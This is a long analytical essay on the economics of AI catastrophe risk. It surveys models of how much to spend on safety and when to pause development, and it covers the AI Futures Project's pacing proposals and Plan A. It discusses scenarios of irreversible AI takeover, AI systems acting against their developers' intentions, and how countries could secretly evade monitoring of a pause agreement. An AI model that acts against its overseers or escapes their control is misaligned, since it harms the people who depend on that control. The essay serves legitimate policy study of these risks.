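The most quoted result in Growiec and Prettner's paper is that the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove an assumed 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance of extinction after 50 years. They calculate this only for risk aversion of 1, where the choice of minimum matters less. With growth of 30 percent and impatience of 3 percent, the planner would give up 25 percent, or 20 percent with Lashkari's ratio.

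The amount depends heavily on discounting and on how long the payments last. A planner who pays for only ten years must give up far more each year to bear the same total burden. The last column converts the published figures to equivalent ten-year payments.

| Yearly impatience | Share of consumption paid forever | Equivalent share if paid for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 96% | almost 100% |
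| 1% | 52% | almost 100% |
| 3% | 25% | 67% |
| 5% | 18% | 39% |

A patient planner spends more because most of what extinction would destroy lies in a distant and very rich future. Jones's short calculation leaves out that future, which is much of the reason the two results are so far apart. His spending of 5 percent for two decades protects the remaining lives of people already alive, at their present standard of living, while the spending of 25 percent protects an endless future that gets 30 percent richer every year.

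Growiec and Prettner say that their 10 percent applies even to the views of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger negligible. But that figure is conditional on the AI having already taken over. In their illustration of LeCun's position, such an AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving and then a 1 percent chance of taking over. Combined with the 2 percent risk after a takeover, this makes the total risk about 0.01 percent. Allowing for the first two probabilities reduces the planner's 25 percent to about 0.14 percent of consumption a year.

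### The ordinary cost-benefit case

Governments can justify some spending without a theory of the distant future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They combine published risk estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and conclude that an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

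They propose measures against all three dangers that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume that together these would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that means 181,500 fewer expected deaths.

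Their next assumptions are deliberately conservative. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, which gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit comes only after ten years, discounted at 7 percent a year. This reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still 1.6 times the cost. With less cautious assumptions (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

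About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think this matters politically. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations could demand almost any sacrifice from its present citizens, and they would vote it out. Cost-benefit analysis is based on what those citizens would pay for their own safety, so it rarely justifies spending much more than that. They also point out that countries could share the cost of measures too expensive for any one of them.

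The programme would cost about $40 billion a year, or 0.13 percent of US output, well below Jones's 1 percent. Most of the money would go to pandemic defence, including a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion over the decade. On the conservative assumptions, that part would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by 0.0015 points, or about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but Shulman and Thornley don't show that the AI measures would achieve it. They defend the 0.1-point reduction for the whole programme by asking readers to imagine many possible worlds and agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand.

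### What would the money buy?

Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, admires Jones's paper for taking on an important question with little data. But he points out that the costs of fighting Covid-19 were well defined, whereas it is less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of. He also adds the missing elasticity to the short calculation, which changes the right amount to spend from $100,000 per person to $100,000 times the elasticity. At Jones's cautious value of 0.01, which Lashkari marks with question marks, that is $1,000 per person.

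Spending this much on safety would be difficult in practice. Jones's minimum of 1 percent of output is about what the United States spends on preventing climate change, which Lashkari puts at 0.6 to 1.2 percent. But climate money goes to things that people already know how to build, such as wind farms. At $400,000 per researcher, as assumed above for Anthropic's engineers, $310 billion a year would employ 775,000 people. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. That number has surely grown, but no government could increase it a thousandfold in a few years and expect each new researcher to achieve as much as the first 400.

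Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development as cleanly as Jones assumes, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Much of a large safety budget might therefore be forgone growth, as much of the cost of Covid-19 was. Whether that is worthwhile depends on when a slowdown happens.

An economist can work out the most that removing a given share of the risk would be worth without knowing which safety measures to fund. The table uses a 1 percent risk and a value of 10 million dollars per life, with payments spread over ten years and no discounting. The last column gives Jones's published optimal spending if money can remove at most that share of the risk.

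| Share of the risk removed | Worth per person | Most worth paying each year | US total each year | Jones's published optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $50,000 | 5.9% of output | $1.7 trillion | 15.8% |
| A fifth | $20,000 | 2.4% | $680 billion | 5.9% |
| A hundredth | $1,000 | 0.12% | $34 billion | 0% |

In the first two rows, Jones's optimum is higher than the most that the result could be worth, again because the units don't match. The other columns are upper limits, and a programme that achieved the same result for less would be better value. Spending 1 percent of output for ten years costs $8,500 per person and breaks even if it removes about a twelfth of the risk. Even a programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth $34 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. The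 gap supports their claim that the world spends too little, provided that the risk is near 1 percent and the extra money has some effect.

The estimates differ most on how effective safety spending is. Shulman and Thornley's programme reduces each American's chance of dying by 0.055 percentage points for about $1,200 per person. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the same reduction costs about $14,400, or twelve times as much. Part of the gap may be real, because Shulman and Thornley include pandemic measures that are better understood than AI safety. But neither figure is based on measurements of how much a safety programme changes the chance of a catastrophe. Jones chose a baseline effectiveness of 50 percent and tried values from 0 to 99 percent. At the bottom of that range, the right amount to spend is zero.

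## When do long-run models say it is worth waiting?

Developers can also reduce the risk by taking more time, as Amodei proposes, instead of spending more money. Economists who model this choice give two reasons to wait. Society may learn how dangerous the technology is before committing to it, and safety researchers make more progress before the most dangerous systems arrive. But the systems already in use remain a danger during the delay, and so do the pandemics and wars that better AI might help to prevent. Waiting also delays AI's benefits, and this loss is larger the more AI speeds up growth.

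### Waiting to learn

Suppose a new AI system has an 80 percent chance of bringing society a benefit of 100 and a 20 percent chance of causing a harm of 300, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in wide use. Launching it at once is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20 on average. Now suppose waiting a year would reveal whether the system is beneficial or harmful, but would shrink every later gain or loss by a tenth. Society would launch it only if it were beneficial, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90, or 72 on average. Economists call the extra 52 an option value because it comes from keeping the option not to launch. If the year revealed nothing, waiting would be worth only 18, and launching at once would be better.

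Some dangers only show up in use, so society might have to release the system at a tenth of full scale for a year to learn the same thing. It would then suffer a tenth of the harm in the bad case. The trial would be worth 0.8 × (10 + 81) − 0.2 × 30, or 66.8, which is still much better than a full launch.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, point out that earlier models include only one kind of learning. Society learns by waiting in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and by using the technology in Gans's. Koh and Sanguanmoo combine the two and ask how a regulator should restrain a firm that is more eager than society to scale up. In the example above, a firm that bore only a twelfth of the harm would launch immediately, because it would value launching at 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 25 = 75 and waiting at 72.

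The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast she would scale up if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information. She revises it as evidence comes in. The firm may go slower than the cap without penalty, but not faster.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that under this rule society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator had steered the technology herself, whatever else the firm knows. No other tax or limit in their model guarantees more, because the regulator can't improve on her own best path if the firm has no extra information. If the firm does know more, it will stay below the cap only when it sees a reason to, and any reason strong enough to hold back an eager firm also justifies holding back for society's sake. When the technology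 has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The result still holds if safety research can make a dangerous technology safe over time, as long as making it safe is no easier at larger scale.

The proof assumes a single firm that knows at least as much as the regulator, a technology that nobody can scale back, and a cap that the regulator can enforce, so it doesn't cover a rival country outside the regulator's control. It also shows only that the rule has the best worst-case outcome, and another rule might do better on average. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a kind of speed limit, but it would have this guarantee only if regulators derived it this way and kept adjusting it as they learned more.

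### State hazard and step hazard

Waiting is itself dangerous if the systems already in use can cause a catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) distinguishes this danger, state hazard, from step hazard, the danger of advancing further. State hazard builds up with the time spent at a capability level, because each month a system has another chance to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard arises each time a developer trains a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. If step hazard depends only on how far capability advances, slowing down leaves it unchanged and adds months of state hazard. In Gan's main scenario, one set of limits on research computing lengthens a dangerous period from 18 to 30 months. If safety research achieved nothing in that time, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 80 percent.

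Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the same distinction to technology as a whole. They argue that speeding up all technology usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Halting progress isn't safe once a dangerous technology exists, because even a hazard of 0.2 percent a year adds up to a 50 percent probability of catastrophe after about 350 years. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more for safety, so risk may rise at first and then fall as the economy grows. Acceleration brings the safer period forward, but Goff (2025) notes in a summary of the paper that it may still raise short-term risk and reduce civilisation's life expectancy.

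The argument weakens if haste is dangerous. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), running risky experiments sooner doesn't change their total risk unless the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. For example, if an advance carries a state hazard of 0.01 for each year it takes and a step hazard of 0.04 divided by the number of years, the total is 0.05 over one year, 0.04 over two and 0.05 over four. Two years is the safest pace. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high.

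This is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a weaker one against pacing AI. The 2024 result applies to acceleration that speeds up protective technologies as much as dangerous ones, whereas most pacing proposals would slow AI capabilities while safety research continues. Also, even if the safest rate of progress is above zero, it could be well below the current rate.

### What one more month is worth

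Whether a pause in AI development lowers the risk depends on what safety researchers achieve during it. Gan shows that a short pause reduces the risk when

m × A > w

A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is the monthly rate at which research reduces it, and w is the monthly hazard of waiting. One more month of research reduces every later hazard by about the fraction m, which lowers the total by m × A, but waiting that month adds w.

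Gan's scenario covers the transition from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. The numbers follow a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which the transition takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent probability that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Research reduces later hazards at a rate of 0.0861 a month, while pausing at the start carries a hazard of 0.00235 a month. The first month of a pause therefore removes 0.0861 × 1.386, or 0.119, from the cumulative hazard and adds 0.002.

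Waiting stops being worthwhile if the research rate falls below 0.00235 / 1.386, or about 0.0017 a month, a fiftieth of Gan's figure. This calculation keeps the hazard ahead at 1.386. If weaker research also made development at full speed more dangerous, the break-even rate would be lower.

Gan chose the rate of 0.0861 so that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, the outcome the AI Futures Project expects from a strict safety regime. Nobody has measured the real rate, so the wide margin is not evidence that pauses work. The calculation does show that an early pause can be worthwhile even if research is slow, because in this scenario the first systems are not very dangerous and nearly all of the hazard comes later.

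The margin shrinks as the systems become more dangerous. Gan's equations give the following values for a pause that starts later.

| Start of the pause | Hazard still ahead | Saved by a month of research | Added by a month of waiting | Break-even research rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.0017 |
| Month 6 | 1.34 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.0039 |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
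| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | 0.28 |

After about month 15.9, another month of waiting adds more hazard than it removes. By month 17, the break-even rate is higher than the 0.24 a month the developer could reach by putting all its computing into safety research.

The condition also assumes that the developer resumes at its old speed. In practice its computing power would have grown during the pause, so it could move through the later stages faster. This can reduce the risk by shortening the time it spends with the most dangerous systems. With growing computing power, a 12-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if research achieves nothing. That result requires step hazard to be proportional to speed. If fast advances are disproportionately dangerous, catching up after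 a pause could add risk instead.

### The people alive now

Gan counts only the danger from AI, but people also die of other causes while they wait. These deaths are central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure their diseases and stop them ageing.

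He first compares launching it now with never launching it. People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If their yearly risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97 percent.

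That threshold depends on giving the thousandth year of life the same weight as the next one, and on AI extending lives enormously. Discounting future years at 3 percent lowers it to about 44 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent even without discounting.

When Bostrom's model includes safety research, waiting often becomes worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years. Discounting lengthens the best delay if life after the launch is no better than life now. The best delay is shorter if life afterwards is much better. For many settings, he recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

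Gan, by contrast, finds that the early months of a pause are worth the most. The two differ because Gan's main scenario holds research productivity constant, whereas Bostrom thinks researchers may learn more from a system close to the final one. If productivity instead triples over the period and half of the early knowledge becomes outdated, the best start for a 12-month pause in Gan's model moves from month 0 to about month 9. A late pause also makes more sense if developers can keep the finished system from doing harm while they study it.

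Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, accepts much of Bostrom's reasoning but disputes how long a delay it supports. Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of dying at 0.75 percent, based on about 60 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. Bostrom's assumption of 40 remaining years of life implies 2.5 percent. Carlsmith's figure is better for a delay of a few years because it reflects how many people would actually die in that time. Over several decades, the rate would rise as today's population aged.

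Carlsmith also thinks it would be a serious moral omission to ignore future generations. For them, the relevant hazard is that some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation during the delay. He puts this at about 0.1 percent a year. Damon Binder had modelled this version of the problem in 2021. According to Bostrom, Binder found that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If the launch risk r falls at a yearly rate α and the yearly hazard of waiting is w, this means waiting as long as

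α × r > w × (1 − r)

The left side is the launch risk that another year of research removes. The right side is the chance that a launch would have gone well but a death or catastrophe happens during that year of waiting. The table shows how long to wait under this rule if the launch risk starts at 50 percent. It assumes that a successful launch would end the waiting hazard completely and that nothing else matters.

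| Rate at which launch risk falls each year | People alive now, hazard 2.5% | People alive now, hazard 0.75% | Civilisation, hazard 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | launch at once | 30 years | 118 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 20 years | 39 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 7 years | 11 years |

The same rule can imply launching at once or waiting more than a century, depending on whose survival counts and how fast safety improves. With Bostrom's hazard, both slow and fast progress shorten the wait, as he also found, because slow progress makes waiting pointless and fast progress soon makes the launch safe enough. Carlsmith concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

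In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom doesn't claim to have found the best date overall. According to a note on the forum version, he had planned to analyse the risk to humanity's whole future as well but left it for later work. One critic in the discussion expected people to quote the paper in favour of acceleration anyway. A reply, apparently by Bostrom, called the interests of existing people one possible component of a fuller view. Another commenter defended the approach by arguing that governments already decide on a narrower basis, giving little weight to people in other countries or in the distant future, but this doesn't show that governments should decide this way.

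### Restraint in practice

These models assume that someone can start and stop a slowdown at the right moment. Carlsmith supports restraint but considers this assumption far from reality. He disagrees with advocates who would pause even for a risk of 1 percent or less, however fast safety is improving, or who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety. Since delay has its own risks, he wants governments to keep weighing the benefits of continuing it against the drawbacks. He would rather apply safety standards again at each new level of capability than impose one long pause.

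Countries may have more reason to cooperate than the usual picture of an arms race suggests. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if a country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has a strong reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing alone raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent, which could easily outweigh the advantage of winning. Both sides could then hold back without anyone forcing them to. This fails if either country's leaders don't believe in the danger.

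His greatest concern about international restraint is that it could concentrate power. Governments might merge AI development into a single project, or rely on one country with overwhelming military strength to enforce the rules. Restraint could also cause democratic countries to lose their lead over authoritarian ones.

Approving new systems would also be difficult. Within one country, a regulator can examine each company's confidential evidence of safety and keep it from competitors. An international body would probably include staff from rival countries, so the United States would have to assume that any secrets it shared would reach China. Those secrets could then speed up a hidden project and reduce the time gained by pausing.

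Hidden projects also limit how long a pause can last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for the same performance every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, or faster if AI automates the research. Carlsmith expects that a large coalition could prevent anyone from building world-threatening AI for at least a few years, but seriously doubts that it could do so for decades. Most of the waits in the table above are longer than a few years, so enforcement might fail well before the models' optimal launch dates. He still thinks a pause of a few years would be worthwhile, because he expects the first years of extra safety research to be the most valuable.

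## Can one model join near-term feasibility to long-run risk?

Models of delay assume that someone can hold AI development back, while engineers who assess the tools for doing so leave out how much danger the delay would remove. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to connect the two by asking whether a regulator could limit both danger and delay, given how quickly safety research makes AI safer. Gan takes the limits from proposals by the AI Futures Project, the group that estimated the effect of Amodei's waiting period.

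### Four ways to pace a developer

The AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026, about a week after the open letter from AI company employees. The group wrote it in under a week and calls the proposals tentative. The document gives the US government four options, roughly in order of difficulty.

| Option | Example |
|---|---|
| Pause on improving the most capable models | All computing goes to serving outside customers |
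| Minimum computing shares | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research |
| Lag on the models used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier |
| Cap on risk | Less than a 1% existential risk per company per month |

The group thinks the government could impose a pause almost immediately, and sees it as a stopgap. The pause would have loopholes, since companies could generate training data in advance and their staff could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

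The minimum shares would leave 5 percent of computing for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the group would make companies publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that slipped in capability research would then pay the full cost of work that its competitors could also use. But the publication rule might also lead companies to keep their best methods out of safety experiments, making those experiments less relevant to their newest models. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent and raising it once the rules work.

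A lag has the largest effect when progress is fast. If models improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is almost as good as a new one, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to object to the lag. The group recommends using either the lag or the minimum shares, but not both.

The risk cap is its ideal, because a company could comply by choosing a safer but less efficient design instead of slowing down. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over a coming period. These estimates would be subjective. Companies would press for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

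The group made up the example behind Gan's scenario to illustrate the cap. In the example, the 18-month transition at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the cap reduces this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says the lower figure means an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three leading companies.

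That last figure fits only if the transition still takes about 18 months. Over that time, three companies that each carry a risk of 1 percent a month have a combined hazard of 0.54, or a probability of 42 percent. If the cap slowed the transition to 30 months, the same monthly risk would give a probability of 59 percent, and each company would have to average about 0.6 percent a month to keep the probability at 40 percent.

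The extra 12 months come from the group's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped. China is only four to eight months behind, but much of its progress depends on copying American models and methods, and it would have no new ones to copy if the US stopped.

### Two promises and one unknown

Gan turns these proposals into two promises. A "ceiling" limits the monthly hazard of catastrophe, and a "deadline" limits the delay in reaching any level of capability, here to 12 months. Whether a regulator can keep both depends on safety productivity, or how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard.

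In the model, a developer's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, 50 percent of it goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Capability research produces stronger models, which then speed up the research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that lowers the hazard of every later model:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

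Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. At Gan's assumed productivity, a month of research with the usual 5 percent share of computing raises S by 0.086. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing and that the other half grows with the square root of the share. Putting all computing into safety research therefore multiplies the share by 20 but the speed of learning by only 2.74 (0.5 + 0.5 × √20).

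The feasibility test follows from these numbers:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would come within 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The hazard must therefore fall about 57-fold.
2. A 57-fold reduction takes 5.8 halvings.
3. With all computing in safety research, S grows by 0.086 × 2.74, or 0.236 a month. Each halving takes 0.69 / 0.236, or 2.9 months, and all of them together take 17.2 months.
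4. The deadline leaves 30 months, the original 18 plus 12.
5. Safety productivity must therefore be at least 17.2 / 30, or 0.57, of the assumed value.

If productivity is lower than that, no rule can satisfy both promises. The test is also lenient, because it lets the developer use all its computing for safety for all 30 months, which would leave none for building the final model.

The same equations can be solved for other inputs, including the lead time that near-term assessors estimate. The table assumes that safety research keeps its usual 5 percent share until the new rule takes effect.

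| Change to the example | Minimum safety productivity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| The deadline allows 6 months of delay, not 12 | 0.72 |
| The rule takes effect 6 months late | 0.66 |
| The rule takes effect 12 months late | 0.77 |
| Full-speed risk is 10%, with the same ceiling | 0.21 |

A year spent hiring auditors and writing rules therefore raises the minimum by about a third. The assumed full-speed risk has an even larger effect. If it is 10 percent, the final hazard only has to fall about fourfold.

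### What it costs to learn first

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a workable policy exists, so Gan constructs one. For the first 12 months the developer puts all its computing into safety research and builds nothing stronger. It then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent, and the rest goes to safety.

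This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any policy would work. At 0.69, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the original example. This low figure is due to the policy rather than the ceiling, since a hazard just below the ceiling for all 30 months would give a 77 percent probability.

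Customers get nothing for those 30 months, yet Gan puts the loss at only 13 percent of the value of five years of services, because computing power grows so fast that, at full speed, the first two years provide just 7 percent of that value. Measured over two years, the loss is total. The model leaves out that a company with no revenue for two and a half years would need someone else to pay for its chips.

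The 13 percent also leaves out the chance that nobody survives to use the services. Suppose a catastrophe would end them. Learning first then delivers 0.87 × 0.92, or 80 percent, of what customers would get at full speed without a catastrophe. Full-speed development delivers about 27 percent, because it usually ends in disaster. If all the hazards are scaled down together, learning first still gives customers more as long as the full-speed risk is above roughly 15 percent. The survey medians of 5 or 10 percent are below that, so anyone who accepts them has to justify learning first by the lives it saves.

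The policy of learning first also depends on early safety research remaining useful for much stronger models. If half of the knowledge becomes obsolete during the transition, the policy requires a productivity of 1.07, which is more than Gan assumes.

### Which option does best?

Gan also compares rules modelled on the group's four options, each adjusted to use up the full year of delay; the lag, for example, becomes 21 months instead of nine. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) tests similar rules when a rival country six months behind keeps going at full speed. If the leading country doesn't slow down either, the global risk is 80 percent.

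| Rule | Fall in risk from 75%, in points | Fall if safety research is a quarter as productive | Global risk if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, computing goes to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 71% |
| Pause, research computing goes to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 29% |
| Minimum computing shares | 58.6 | 15.3 | 41% |
| Lag on research models | 6.8 | −12.1 | 87% |
| Risk cap | 10.5 | −24.5 | 97% |

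A negative number means the rule increases risk. The AI Futures Project's preferred option therefore does badly, and with a racing rival it does worst of all. In Gan's version of the cap, the developer slows down only when the hazard reaches the ceiling, which happens late in the transition. The developer then spends the extra months with the most dangerous models, and the rival has time to catch up.

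The group wants the slowdown to come late because it expects more capable AI to be better at safety research, but Gan's main example assumes that it is no better. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the transition, the cap lowers the risk by 65 points, slightly more than any other rule. Gan's cap also doesn't let the developer comply by using safer designs, only by slowing down and moving computing into safety research. The cap's low ranking is therefore a weak reason to reject it, though it is a reason to find out whether safety research improves with capability.

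### How long could two countries keep a pause?

The AI Futures Project expects a US slowdown to gain at most about a year, and an international agreement to gain years or even decades. In *AI 2040*, the group's scenario for such an agreement (Plan A), the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

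During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities. The pause starts six years after the deal, which is within the five and a half to eight years that a new chip feature may need.

Gan asks how long such a pause could last if either country could cheat. In the example, one country is six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader's discoveries, and this source shrinks as the gap closes. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A secret project that starts later in the pause therefore moves faster, and the leader has less time to notice and respond.

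Gan describes each government's choice with made-up payoffs. Each gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A government that secretly advances gets 3.2, unless its rival finds out in time and restarts, in which case both are back in the race and get 1.0. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

Once p reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or 32 percent, this payoff is no better than the 2.5 from cooperating. A fairly small chance of detection is therefore enough to deter a government that reasons this way, even though a secret project would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

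As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to find violations sooner to keep p at 32 percent, and faster detection costs more. Neither government will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

| Months into the pause | Time for a secret project to catch up | Cost of the monitoring needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
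| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, after which at least one government would rather race than cooperate. If the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, cooperation is safer and worth more to both sides, so it lasts 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling that cost rules out an agreement from the start.

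Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, about three times the basic figure and nearly twice the longest one, 31.8 months. The longest figure comes from Gan's example of a 36-month pause, where the game stops applying after month 31.8 because a secret project could no longer catch up before the pause ends. Under the same equations, cooperation in a 60-month pause with half-price monitoring fails at about month 37. For cooperation to last until the end, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of Gan's baseline. By then a secret project could catch up in little more than a month, so the other side would also have to restart almost immediately.

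This comparison with Plan A is only rough, because Gan's two countries pause when the leader's AI can fully automate coding, whereas Plan A stops when AI reaches the level of top human experts. A secret project under Plan A would therefore start from much more capable models.

The 18.9-month figure also depends on other inputs that nobody has measured. If a government needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation lasts only 10.9 months. If the rival has as much computing power as the leader and is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months even at the beginning, and no agreement holds at the baseline cost.

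The assumed danger of a race also matters, because two governments that both take it seriously could find it harder to deter each other. In the game, governments believe that a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, half the 80 percent in Gan's own simulations. At 80 percent, a government that caught its rival cheating would rather lose the race than join it, and the rival, knowing this, would have no reason to fear detection. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation can last from then until month 10.4.

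Gan doesn't present any of these dates as a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The more reliable finding is that a pause becomes harder to police as computing power grows, even if neither side's models improve.

### Plan A's critics

Some critics oppose any slowdown. Semafor reported that supporters of faster AI development reject the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, answered that the group is "not exactly de-growthers" and that people must avoid the risks to get the benefits. Even during the slowdown, economic growth would roughly double every year, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a podcast about the plan.

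Other critics doubt that the plan is politically feasible. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's "linchpin" in *Introducing Plan A*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Readers asked who could negotiate such a deal, and one called the plan a "wish-list" that assumes the United States makes only good decisions. Another asked how the plan would change if AI progressed faster or slower than expected.

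The group calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of". Lawfare, which interviewed Kokotajlo, describes the method as "scenario scrutiny", in which people test a proposal by writing out in detail how it might work. This is a fair defence of writing a scenario whose politics may never happen, but it doesn't answer the readers' question about who would make the deal. Nor can a scenario in which governments cooperate show how likely they are to do so.

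The most technical objections came in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. One commenter argued that controlling large data centres isn't enough, because researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Plan A would make research public, but the commenter wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research, as the United States did with military radar. Someone who appeared to be one of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks but might be worth trying if the political will existed.

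Another participant warned that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. In Gan's terms, monitoring would then be too expensive for any agreement. Openness, however, could give the algorithm to everyone else as well.

Another commenter would restrict the supply of computing power, which Plan A allows to grow, and let algorithms keep improving. They thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Someone replied that it was one of about five plans that can compete with the published one.

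Gan's equations give this idea some support. If two countries are equally capable and a 12-month lead would be decisive, cooperation lasts 12.4 months when computing power doubles every six months. When it doubles every three years, cooperation lasts about 60 months, the length of Plan A's pause. But like any limit on chip production, this would slow the spread of chips with new monitoring features, which would take about ten years to reach 90 percent of capacity. Inspectors would have to rely on modified existing chips or on methods that need no special hardware. A hidden data centre would also hold a larger share of the world's computing power, giving its owner a greater advantage.

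Some participants preferred "Plan S", a much longer halt that one of them described as lasting more than 25 years. One of Plan A's authors replied that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". The group appears unsure how long a pause should be, and Gan's results suggest that the longer options depend most on limiting computing power.

### The missing measurement

Every result in Gan's first paper is relative to a value for safety productivity that nobody has measured. Gan fitted that value to the AI Futures Project's figures of 75 and 40 percent, which the group gave "for the sake of example". Gan also applied the 40 percent to a 12-month pause, although the group had given it for a risk cap. The minimum productivity of 0.57 is therefore a fraction of a guessed value, and a regulator would have no way to find out whether actual productivity met it.

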